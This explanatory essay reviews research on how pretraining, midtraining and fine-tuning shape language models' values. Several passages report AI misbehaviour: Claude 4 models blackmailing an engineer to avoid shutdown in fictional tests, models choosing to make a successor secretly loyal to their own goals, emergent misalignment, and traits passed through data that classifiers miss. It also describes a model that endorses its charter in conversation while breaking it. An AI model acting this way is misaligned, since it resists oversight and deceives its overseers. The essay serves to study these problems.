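In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured something closer to advice. They asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, including whether to stop immigration, and generated five answers to each. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers defined a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance and tracked it through fine-tuning in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion.

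Supervised fine-tuning changed the stances quickly. When the researchers trained the smaller Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. That probability came close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training. On Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, neutrality barely changed and support for immigration rose by 15 points. Neither dataset was meant to teach a view on immigration. The chatbot in WildChat often gave neutral answers or refused to answer, and Llama apparently learned to do the same.

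Preference optimisation usually made less difference. Bhatia and colleagues tried three algorithms with two popular datasets and concluded that this stage seldom realigns a model's values, though their figures are more mixed. Support on climate change rose by 27 percentage points with an algorithm called SimPO, while the probability of each stance on abortion moved by no more than 5 points with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used for RLHF.

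One likely reason for the small changes is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets often take the same position and differ only in style or tone. In the KL formula, the position then adds nothing to the difference in reward, so the odds of each position stay the same. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues created 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a value and one that opposed it. Training on these prompts with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, raised the smaller Llama's support for immigration by 53 points when the preferred answers supported it. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, the model moved only partway towards opposing it, since it had seldom done so before.

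Under PPO, support changed by at most 2 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and weakening the penalty did allow larger changes. So even a clear preference for one value may have little effect if the penalty is strong enough. But the penalty kept the model close to its state after supervised fine-tuning, which had already moved it away from its pretrained stances. The researchers did not vary pretraining, so their finding that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values concerns only the stages after pretraining.

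*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) found larger changes during preference optimisation. The study examined Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights whose developers have published every stage of training. Safety-related values strengthened during supervised fine-tuning and weakened during preference optimisation with DPO.

A longer account of this research, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, describes the test used to measure the values, which has 43,960 queries that each set two of 265 values against each other without naming them. A language model judges how far an answer favours each value, and the researchers combine these judgements into a ranking, much as chess players are ranked from their games. The base model put little weight on safety, as expected of a model that simply continues harmful requests. That weight rose later, probably because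 the supervised data included examples of safe behaviour. Reinforcement learning, the final stage, changed the values very little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

The drop in safety-related values is harder to interpret because of refusals. If a user asks for a pirated textbook, refusing best demonstrates respect for intellectual property. Refusals also score highly on many other values in the test, such as sensitivity to trauma. A model that starts refusing less often overall will therefore appear to lose many values at once, even if only its tendency to refuse has changed. Among 12 leading models in the same test, these values tended to rank high for Claude models and low for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. This difference may mostly reflect how readily each model refuses.

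Sun and colleagues found that most of Olmo's value change during preference optimisation came from its reduced tendency to refuse. When they made a version of the test with queries and model answers that avoid refusals, value changes were less closely related to refusal, but still related. A model that is cautious about one kind of request tends to be cautious about others too, so it may be impossible to separate refusal from values completely.

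In another experiment, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a sample of Olmo's preference data. Training on the swapped answers made Olmo safer, and it changed the model's values more than training on the original answers did. Apparently, it was easier to reinforce the caution Olmo had learned in supervised fine-tuning than to reverse it. Bhatia and colleagues saw the same asymmetry with immigration. In both cases, though, the effect that persisted came from earlier fine-tuning rather than from pretraining.

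### Pretraining on stories about AI

To find out what pretraining contributes, researchers have to change the pretraining text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained from scratch. The first model learned from ordinary web text, and the second from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that showed AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

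The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, the model designs its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The ordinary base model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time, and the model that had read little about AI chose it 31 per cent of the time. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate to 51 per cent, while documents about well-behaved AI reduced it to 9 per cent. On questions about situations the added documents did not cover, the documents about well-behaved AI still reduced the rate from 40 to 6 per cent, but those about badly behaved AI had no effect.

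All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model pretrained with good documents. This is the clearest evidence that something from pretraining can survive fine-tuning, because pretraining text was the only intended difference between the models.

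The model trained on bad documents didn't fit the pattern. It behaved worse than the ordinary model before fine-tuning but better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that its extra exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for fine-tuning to target. If so, pretraining can affect how a model responds to later training, as well as the answers it gives before that training.

The added documents also did not have to come early. When the researchers included them only in the last 1 per cent of the base model's training, the fine-tuned model was just 2 percentage points worse than one that had seen them throughout. Their effect therefore doesn't seem to require a formative period at the start, which makes it less like an inherited disposition. The good behaviour also survived fine-tuning whose safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, and hardly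 covered deception or seeking power.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tried training that did address it. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model continues to predict text, now from selected documents. The researchers invented a dispatcher's job, choosing ships and crews for trading runs. They trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then taught all the models the job with 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

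When the two motives later called for different choices, midtraining determined which one the model followed. In GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model in the study at about 110 billion weights, the version trained on the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and the version trained on profit chose the profitable crew 92 per cent of the time. The researchers then replaced only 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive. After that, the charter-trained version followed the charter 13 per cent of the time, and the profit-trained version chose profit 46 per cent of the time.

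This makes sense if earlier training mainly fills in what later training leaves open. The 8,028 ambiguous examples fit both motives, so they didn't push the model away from either, but the other 164 conflicted with one of them. Models with 12 and 27 billion weights were similarly sensitive to conflicting examples across a wide range of amounts of midtraining.

Midtraining was also less reliable when fine-tuning left gaps. The charter had seven rules, and in one experiment the fine-tuning examples clearly favoured the charter but demonstrated only five of them. Midtraining on documents about the charter raised the rate at which the other two were followed from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26 to 37 per cent in the 27-billion-weight model. The gain was smaller when the documents only described those two rules, without examples of someone following them.

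*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found that a value can fade even when later training is unrelated to it. The researchers trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand artificial documents that presented animal welfare as a normal part of good decisions, and another on questions paired with compassionate answers. On 26 test questions about situations such as farming and wildlife management, the version trained on documents scored 77 per cent and the other 40 per cent.

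After 2,500 examples of ordinary fine-tuning unrelated to animals, the scores were 48 and 42 per cent. After 5,000, both were about 52 per cent and the difference was no longer significant. The form of the text does not fully explain the early advantage, because the documents gave the model about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers did. Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe training on documents as more robust than training on answers, which is hard to reconcile with their animal scores. But concern for humans, which the documents never mentioned, remained higher after further fine-tuning than in a comparison model trained on documents about urban density.

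These results seem to conflict with those of Tice and colleagues. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training matters, because in this comparison they added their documents to a model that had already been fine-tuned, while Tice and colleagues began with base models. Tice and colleagues also added far more data, about 5.5 billion tokens in their main experiment, which is roughly a thousand times as many as the animal study used. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives some evidence that timing matters. In its experiments, further fine-tuning quickly erased a habit of reflecting on safety that a model had learned only after pretraining, but the habit lasted better if the model had also practised it during pretraining. That model had more practice overall, so the comparison doesn't isolate timing.

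### Changing one value can change others

Fine-tuning can also alter values that nobody meant to change. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tried to instil 15 values, one at a time, in eight models with 8 to 13 billion weights. For each value, they selected pairs of answers in which only one answer expressed it, and used DPO to make answers expressing that value more likely.

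Training a model to express one value often strengthened related ones. Models trained for creativity also expressed more innovation, and those trained for justice expressed more fairness. Models became more validating and used more human-like language whichever value they were trained for. Training for honesty or empathy made them refuse more harmful requests, but training for creativity made them refuse fewer, and its effect was larger than that of training for violence or deception.

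The researchers measured these side effects in models that were also prompted to express the value, so the effects can't all be due to training. Training alone raised the average share of answers expressing the intended value from 1.4 to 8.8 per cent in Llama's base model, but only from 2.8 to 4.3 per cent in the fully fine-tuned version. An instruction alone had almost no effect on the base model but raised the share to 16.2 per cent in the fine-tuned version. Much of what looks like a newly acquired value in a fine-tuned model may therefore be the result of following instructions in the prompt.

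Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, examined such side effects on a larger scale, with 66 values and four base models of 7 to 32 billion weights. They trained each copy of a model on a single value and measured the effect on the other values. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). Comparing the models' internal activity when they applied the values predicted this better (up to 0.45).

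These internal relationships between values were also very similar across models, possibly because the models had learned from much the same human writing, in which certain values tend to appear together. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, then when fine-tuning changes one value, pretraining could still affect which other values change with it.

Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code can make it behave badly in situations unrelated to code, a side effect called emergent misalignment. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that three narrow datasets known to cause the effect, on finance, medicine and sport, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama similar rankings of values. A small amount of narrow training can evidently shift broad values. But what a model learns from bad code presumably depends on what pretraining has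 already taught it about the kind of person or program that writes such code. Tice and colleagues found, however, that pretraining on stories about well-behaved AI did not protect against emergent misalignment in their tests.

### Words, stances and behaviour

| Study | Model size (billions of weights) | What it measured | Did later training address the value? | What persisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
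| Christian and colleagues | 2–3 in controlled training; 1–70 in comparisons | Preferences between single words | Only indirectly, through general preference data | Differences between base models, unless there was a lot of data |
| Bhatia and colleagues | 3–8 | Stances in written answers | Often not, in standard preference data | Mostly the stances set by supervised fine-tuning |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 | Priorities between values in answers | Yes, partly through refusals | Some of the caution from supervised fine-tuning |
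| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 | Choices between two described actions | Very little | Good behaviour from pretraining text |
| Baines and colleagues | 12–110 | Choices in a simulated job | Yes, in 2 per cent of examples | Statements about the charter, but not reliable obedience to it |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 8 | Concern for animals in written answers | No | No significant advantage after 5,000 examples |

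Most of these findings are compatible. Reward models can inherit a preference for "freedom" over "love" even if supervised fine-tuning determines what a chatbot says about immigration. General preference data seldom requires a choice between those two words, so the base model's preference can persist. Supervised examples provide whole answers to imitate, and a model trained on thousands of neutral answers can learn to be neutral about almost anything. The animal study is the hardest to explain this way, because ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the effect even though the training data didn't contradict the value. The value may have been weakly established, or training on short, generic answers may have made the model less likely to mention animals at all.

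Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, gave each of 106 models 150,000 queries based on surveys of human values. Small differences in wording often changed individual answers, but each model's answers varied around a fairly stable average. They also found that advanced models resemble one another more than people do, and they attribute this to fine-tuning. But they compared finished models, which may be alike partly because their developers pretrained them on similar text.

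It is uncertain how these results apply to the largest commercial models. Most of the controlled experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion weights, and none reproduced the full training of a leading chatbot. The differences that Christian and colleagues found between base models mostly grew with model size, but the largest model that Baines and colleagues tested still stopped following its charter after 164 examples.

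Even that model kept some effects of its earlier training. When asked about the charter in conversation, it described and endorsed the rules about as often as the version that still followed them. In a related experiment with a 26-billion-weight model that wrote out its reasoning, reinforcement learning also left knowledge of the charter intact. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word, used it to narrow down the options, and then chose the profitable crew anyway. Someone who only interviewed the model would have concluded that the value from midtraining was intact.

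## Do later stages of AI development feed back on earlier ones?

Within a single training run, pretraining can affect fine-tuning but not the reverse, because pretraining ends before fine-tuning begins. Fine-tuning can affect pretraining only in a later model, much as dairying seems to have changed human genes only over many generations. This can happen when people publish text written with a model's help, when developers use the model to make training data or make changes after testing it, and when readers pick up its ideas or phrases.

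### Model-written text on the web

Web pages are the largest source of pretraining text, so chatbot text that people publish online may end up in the next model's training data. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured the spread of AI text in 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training. Detectors of AI text make mistakes, so the researchers combined two of them and corrected for their errors using texts of known origin and pages from before 2022. They estimate that 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year until early 2025 and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

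Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) gives a much lower figure, 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimate 33 per cent for English pages, although both teams used the same archive and shared a detector. Pew did not correct for pages the detector missed, and Visokay and colleagues left out very short pages, which may explain part of the gap. Newer pages contain more AI text. Pew found signs of it in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by the company Graphite in which AI's share of new English articles has stayed around half since early 2025. AI's share of the whole web can keep rising even if its share of new articles stays level, because old human pages make up less and less of the web.

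We can't tell from this how much AI text a model learns from, because developers filter the web first. If a filter discarded half of the AI-written pages and a tenth of the others, the AI share would fall from 24 to about 15 per cent. Favouring well-linked sites would also reduce it, since Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 12 per cent of pages in the most central group of sites and 28 per cent in the least central. Text is therefore selected twice, when people decide what to publish and when developers decide what to keep, and both decisions may be unrelated to the values in the text.

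A case at Anthropic shows that such text can change a later model's behaviour. The company's 2025 system card for Claude 4, its report on testing the models, describes an early version of Claude Opus 4 that sometimes acted as if it had orders to dismiss concerns about animal welfare and protect a chicken company called Jones Foods. The orders came from a fictional scenario in an earlier experiment. About 150,000 published transcripts of models' responses in that experiment had entered the pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fiction. The behaviour appeared mostly when a prompt copied the experiment's format or raised animal welfare, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the transcripts affected the model more broadly. The transcripts were unusually numerous and distinctive. Ordinary chatbot prose might have a wider influence but would be much harder to trace.

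### Model collapse

An earlier fear was that models trained on other models' text would deteriorate until they were useless. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to this "model collapse" in 2023 and 2024 with experiments and calculations in which each model learned only from the previous model's output.

Suppose 1 per cent of documents express some unusual view, and each new model learns from 100 documents written by the last one. There is a 37 per cent chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) that none of the 100 expresses the view, in which case it is lost for good. Small populations lose rare gene variants by chance in the same way, which geneticists call drift. With a million documents, the risk in any one generation is negligible. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that in a simple model of this kind, the time until only one variant remains is proportional to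 the amount of data. Taken literally, this result implies that developers could train trillions of models on web-scale data before noticing the start of total collapse.

Later work also questioned the assumption that each model's output replaces everything before it. Nobody deletes the web after training a model, so new text piles up beside the old. Suppose each generation adds *n* documents, and the model has to estimate the average of some quantity whose variance is σ². The expected squared error after *t* generations is:

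data replaced: t × σ²/n

data accumulated: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) × σ²/n

If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, every generation adds a new error of the same size. If the data accumulate, the newest documents at generation *t* are only 1/*t* of the total, so they add only 1/*t*² as much error, and the total error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its original size. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times its original size with replacement but only 1.63 times with accumulation, even though only 1 per cent of the accumulated documents are human-written. Schaeffer and colleagues report that several groups found the same contrast in experiments and in proofs for more general cases.

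Researchers still disagree about whether collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says it is, while *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that such a model can avoid collapse if the model it learns from draws only on stable sources. The disagreement is partly due to inconsistent definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers, and under the strictest, any loss of accuracy compared with purely human data counts.

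For values, I would not take much comfort from a small average error.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare material, though how much and how quickly is unclear. Models could stop mentioning customs that few pages describe, such as the Yasawa taboos, with little change in their overall accuracy.

### Training data from earlier models

Developers also deliberately fine-tune new models on earlier models' answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a verbal habit spread this way. After the launch of GPT-5.1, mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 per cent. OpenAI traced many of them to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of answers but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions. The reward for sounding nerdy had favoured answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

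Goblins also became more common in answers without the Nerdy instructions, and they appeared in many examples in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model launched without a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI did not measure how much of the increase came from reused answers, so the evidence that reuse contributed is circumstantial. Mentioning goblins is hardly a value, but a tendency to flatter or refuse too much could spread in the same way if a reward favoured it and developers reused the answers.

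Developers can search data for words such as "goblin", but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a trait through data that never mentions it. They told a "teacher" model to love owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output in the wrong format and fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the original model, on the remaining numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. According to *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature*, students of GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the teacher had no favourite.

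Harmful behaviour also passed through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Code and written-out reasoning transmitted traits too. Neither manual inspection nor AI classifiers reliably detected the traits in the data.

The effect mostly required teacher and student to have the same starting model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher influenced a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights. Cloud and colleagues proved that, with a shared start, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. In simplified form, the reason is that

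student's shift · teacher's shift ∝ |J × teacher's shift|² ≥ 0

Here a shift is a small change to all the weights, and J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. Training the teacher to prefer owls shifts its weights, which slightly alters its outputs on everything, including numbers. Training the student to match those outputs moves its weights in a direction that partly agrees with the teacher's shift, because the dot product of the two shifts is a square and cannot be negative. A model with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also covers only one small step, whereas real fine-tuning takes many.

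Follow-up experiments suggest that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The trait did not pass to the student when the addition was too small or too large, or when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when tested with the standard instructions it had seen in training, but in 13 per cent without them, compared with 9 per cent before training. These experiments used openly available models. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies to the GPT results.

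Subliminal learning resembles genetic inheritance, and differs from ordinary social learning, in that it works mainly between close relatives and transmits information that means nothing outside the system that reads it. A girl on Yasawa learns a taboo from words and actions she can interpret, and a visitor who spoke the language could learn it too. A person would not come to love owls by reading random numbers written by someone who loves them. Unlike genes, though, a teacher model can pass on a trait it has only just acquired from a prompt.

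### Changes after testing

Developers can also respond to a finished model's behaviour by changing what the next one learns before fine-tuning. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think fine-tuning probably failed to prevent this rather than encouraged it. Most of the safety training consisted of conversations, so when the model had to act on its own with software tools, it apparently relied on what it had learned about AI in pretraining, much of it probably from science fiction. It also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

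The researchers then trained base models on model-written stories about well-behaved AI and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. They fine-tuned the models on conversations afterwards. With a large set of such documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Such improvements also lasted through reinforcement learning, which fits what Tice and colleagues found when they added similar documents to pretraining.

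This is the closest of these loops to coevolution. The behaviour of one fine-tuned model led developers to change an earlier stage of training, and that change altered how fine-tuned models behaved. A description of good conduct passes between models, and Anthropic's staff select it by testing its effects. Strictly, though, they added the documents after ordinary pretraining. Anthropic's response to the Jones Foods episode does reach pretraining. The company now puts machine-readable markers in the transcripts it publishes so that developers can exclude them from later training data.

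### People who write like models

A model could also influence its successors through people who adopt its phrases or opinions and use them in their own writing, which later models train on. Readers would select which phrases and opinions to adopt, perhaps through the same content and prestige biases that affect other cultural variants. A filter for AI-generated text would not catch this writing, because a person wrote it.

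Pew's data show how hard it is to measure whether people borrow language from AI. Between January 2023 and January 2026, em dashes on English-language pages rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and words that models use unusually often, such as "delve", more than doubled. But these counts include pages that AI wrote. If AI wrote a tenth of the text and human habits had not changed, AI text would need about 60 em dashes per 10,000 words, roughly ten times the earlier rate, to produce the whole increase. If AI wrote 30 per cent, about 24 would be enough. Unscripted speech would be better evidence of human borrowing, especially if researchers could compare chatbot users with similar non-users. Even then, if people said "delve" more often, that would not show that they had adopted a chatbot's view of honesty.

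### The Baldwin effect

Learning can also guide evolution without being inherited, as in the Baldwin effect. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated this effect with a simple simulation. Each organism had a network with 20 possible connections, and only one arrangement improved its reproductive success. A gene for each connection made it present, made it absent, or left it for the organism to set by learning. Organisms learned by trying random settings and stopped if they found the right arrangement.

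Without learning, evolution has to find one combination among 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, and a nearly correct combination is no better than a completely wrong one. With learning, an organism with ten correct genes and ten switches has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each trial, so 1,000 trials give it a 62 per cent chance of finding the right combination. With 11 correct genes and nine switches, the chance is 86 per cent. Learning therefore gives organisms with more correct genes an advantage, and those genes spread even though children don't inherit their parents' switch settings.

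In the simulation, populations that could learn found the good network with far fewer than a million organisms, while those that couldn't never found it. There was little pressure to fix the last few connections genetically, because organisms could learn them in a few trials. Hinton and Nowlan deliberately chose an extreme problem. If being nearly right brings some advantage, evolution can improve step by step and needs much less help from learning.

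*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a preprint in the journal eLife, applies the idea to the weights of neural networks. Benjamin Midler and Alejandro Pan Vazquez briefly trained each network in a population on a task, then scored it. The best networks became parents, but their offspring inherited the weights their parents had before training, with small random changes. One task was to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. Across 4,000 generations, the evolving networks did not get better at this task within their brief training. But when the researchers trained them for longer, they mastered it in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved.

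The eLife reviewers considered the evidence incomplete. One pointed out that similar methods already existed, and another asked for a comparison to show how much selection contributed, since the random changes alone could have had a large effect. The weights started between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 4,000 generations without selection, the noise would build up to a standard deviation of about 0.63 (0.01 × √4,000), far larger than the original weights. The size of a network's weights before training can affect how fast it learns, so some of the improvement may have come from accumulated noise.

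Most AI development passes on learned content much more directly. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, and Hinton and Nowlan explained that it would be difficult for organisms because it would require a way to determine which genetic changes would reproduce what the organism had learned. Developers don't have this problem, because they can copy the trained weights or train a new model on the old one's answers.

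Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to advise the woman not to lie to her grandmother. In a Baldwinian process, developers would find out which base models learned this most easily, create new models from their original weights, and discard the honest answers. Every new model would have to learn this again, though perhaps faster. In an ordinary pipeline, developers can put those answers into the next model's training data. This saves much relearning, but the goblins got into GPT-5.5's training data the same way.

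## In what ways is training a model unlike genetic and cultural inheritance?

Copying a trained model's weights copies everything the model has learned. Parents instead pass on a genome far too small to describe a brain, so each child's brain has to grow from compressed instructions and then learn most of what the previous generation knew.

### The genomic bottleneck

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and so takes 2 bits to store, which means the genome can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or 0.78 GB. Patel told Karpathy it was three gigabytes, which would be right if each base pair took up a byte. A language model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB, about 180 times as much as the genome.

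A full description of a human brain would need far more than either. The neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, starts from 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Identifying the neuron at the far end of a connection takes log<sub>2</sub> 10<sup>11</sup>, or about 37 bits, so a list of all the connections would take

10<sup>14</sup> × 37 = 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits

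Specifying every connection in a human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, even without recording the strength of each connection. The worm *C. elegans* has a genome of about 100 million base pairs, which is plenty to specify some 7,000 connections between its 302 neurons. The human genome has to encode rules for wiring a brain instead of listing each connection, and Zador calls this compression the genomic bottleneck.

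He suspects that the bottleneck is useful, because short rules cannot store details and so tend to be general. Genomes can be larger, since the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times the size of ours. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, which suggests that they inherit the ability to make maps and learn what goes on them. Similarly, the usual account of norm psychology is that people inherit a capacity for rules and learn their content.

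In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on artificial networks. A small network, representing the genome, generated the weights of a larger network for recognising handwritten digits. When the small network was 322 times smaller than the larger one, the larger network got 94 per cent of digits right before any training of its own, compared with 98 per cent for a fully trained network and 10 per cent for guessing. At 1,038-fold compression, it got 79 per cent right.

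The compressed networks had less of an advantage in learning. In a harder task with colour photographs, they started ahead but improved no faster than other networks. A genome for digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothes. Passing on only the first layers of the photograph network, which usually detect simple features, helped with a new task, while passing on the last layers made learning worse. So a bottleneck may help general features carry over, but it doesn't guarantee that only general features will. These were image networks trained by gradient descent, so the results provide little direct evidence about human evolution.

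The genomic bottleneck also doesn't show that any particular value must be learned. A genome cannot list every connection in the brain, but a readiness to avoid meat during pregnancy might need only a few bits beyond what the brain already uses to recognise meat. Zador's examples include closely related species of deer mice that dig different burrows. Pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. In an answer to *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that evolution mostly designs an algorithm for learning within a lifetime, and notes that Steven Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby give such learning a smaller role. The genome's limited capacity supports Byrnes's view for most of what people know, but it doesn't settle the disagreement over something as compact as a dislike of cheats.

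Models also have a bottleneck if their code counts as their genes. The code that defines a model's architecture and training algorithm is much smaller than its weights, and a model trained from scratch starts with random weights. But developers can avoid this bottleneck by starting from an earlier model's weights.

### Which stage has the most data?

People inherit their genes first and then take in a larger amount of information from culture. Nobody has measured a person's whole cultural input, but suppose a girl hears or reads 30,000 words a day until she is 20. That comes to 219 million words, or about 1.3 GB of plain text, which is more than her genome can hold. Text and DNA are both repetitive, so comparing their sizes doesn't measure useful information exactly, and the word count leaves out everything she learns by watching.

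In models the order is reversed. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document every stage of training for a family of open models. The base model with 7 billion weights was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, roughly 20,000 times the girl's lifetime total. Midtraining added 100 billion tokens, and a stage for long documents added 50 billion. Supervised fine-tuning of the version that writes out its reasoning used 45.4 billion tokens, or 0.75 per cent of the total from the earlier stages. Later training used 150,000 preference pairs and 104,869 prompts for reinforcement learning.

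The rewards in the last stage also carry little information. Over 1,400 steps, with 64 prompts a step and eight answers to each, the model wrote about 717,000 answers. If every reward were a simple pass or fail, the rewards would carry at most 717,000 bits in total, or about 90 kilobytes. Some rewards were graded, so the real limit is higher, but it is still tiny compared with trillions of tokens of text.

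The amount of training data is a poor measure of its influence, though. In the midtraining experiments of Baines and colleagues, 164 conflicting examples undid most of a model's adherence to its charter. Fine-tuning's share of training also looks larger when measured in computing time than in tokens. Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on their 32-billion-weight model for an additional 21 days, which took about 4,700 GPU-days (days of work by one AI chip). Pretraining took roughly 40,700.

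The line between the stages is also partly a choice. Olmo's developers put instructions and written-out reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for fine-tuning. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats every phase of training as learning at a different speed, so the "end of pretraining" is just where the designers decided to stop one of them. Counting Olmo's midtraining as fine-tuning would raise the later share to about 2.4 per cent, which is still the reverse of the human pattern.

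A better objection is that pretraining compresses too. Patel calculates that Llama 3, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, has only about 0.07 bits of storage per token. It can't store most of the text word for word, and Karpathy calls what remains a "hazy recollection". Pretraining does resemble the bottleneck in this respect. But the weights take up 140 GB, which is enough room for an enormous number of particular facts and customs, quite possibly including the Yasawa taboos.

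### Where the information is kept

Humans store their genetic and cultural inheritances separately, so a child adopted abroad can learn her new family's customs while her genes stay the same. By contrast, Lin emphasises that pretraining and fine-tuning both change the same weights.

This makes it hard to say which stage a value comes from. Suppose a model's tendency to give honest advice depends on two weights multiplied together, both starting at zero. Pretraining raises them to 2 and 3, and fine-tuning adds 1 to each:

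(2 + 1) × (3 + 1) = 12

Pretraining alone would have produced 6 and fine-tuning alone 1. The other 5 exists only because both stages happened, and no one can tell from the final weights, 3 and 4, which stage contributed what. Real models combine billions of weights in far more complicated ways. People's genes and learning also interact, as Feldman's rectangle illustrates, but a biologist can at least read a person's DNA separately from what that person has learned.

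Pretraining and fine-tuning change the same weights, so fine-tuning can overwrite what the model learned in pretraining. The fine-tuned model contains no unchanged copy of the earlier weights. A person's learning, by contrast, doesn't change the DNA sequence she passes on, so her children can inherit a disposition that she spent her life suppressing.

How much training overwrites varies. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on number puzzles using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that Olmo's developers also built on. About 88 per cent of the weights moved by no more than 0.00001, yet the model's score rose from 20.5 to 74.5 per cent. The number of weights that change is therefore a bad guide to how much behaviour changes.

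Developers have a great advantage over biologists because they can use exact copies of a model when they vary one stage of training and keep the other fixed. This is like fostering mouse pups with another species, but without having to wait for animals to grow up. Because both stages change the same weights, nobody can tell where a value came from by looking at where it is stored, but developers can still use experiments to learn what each stage contributed.

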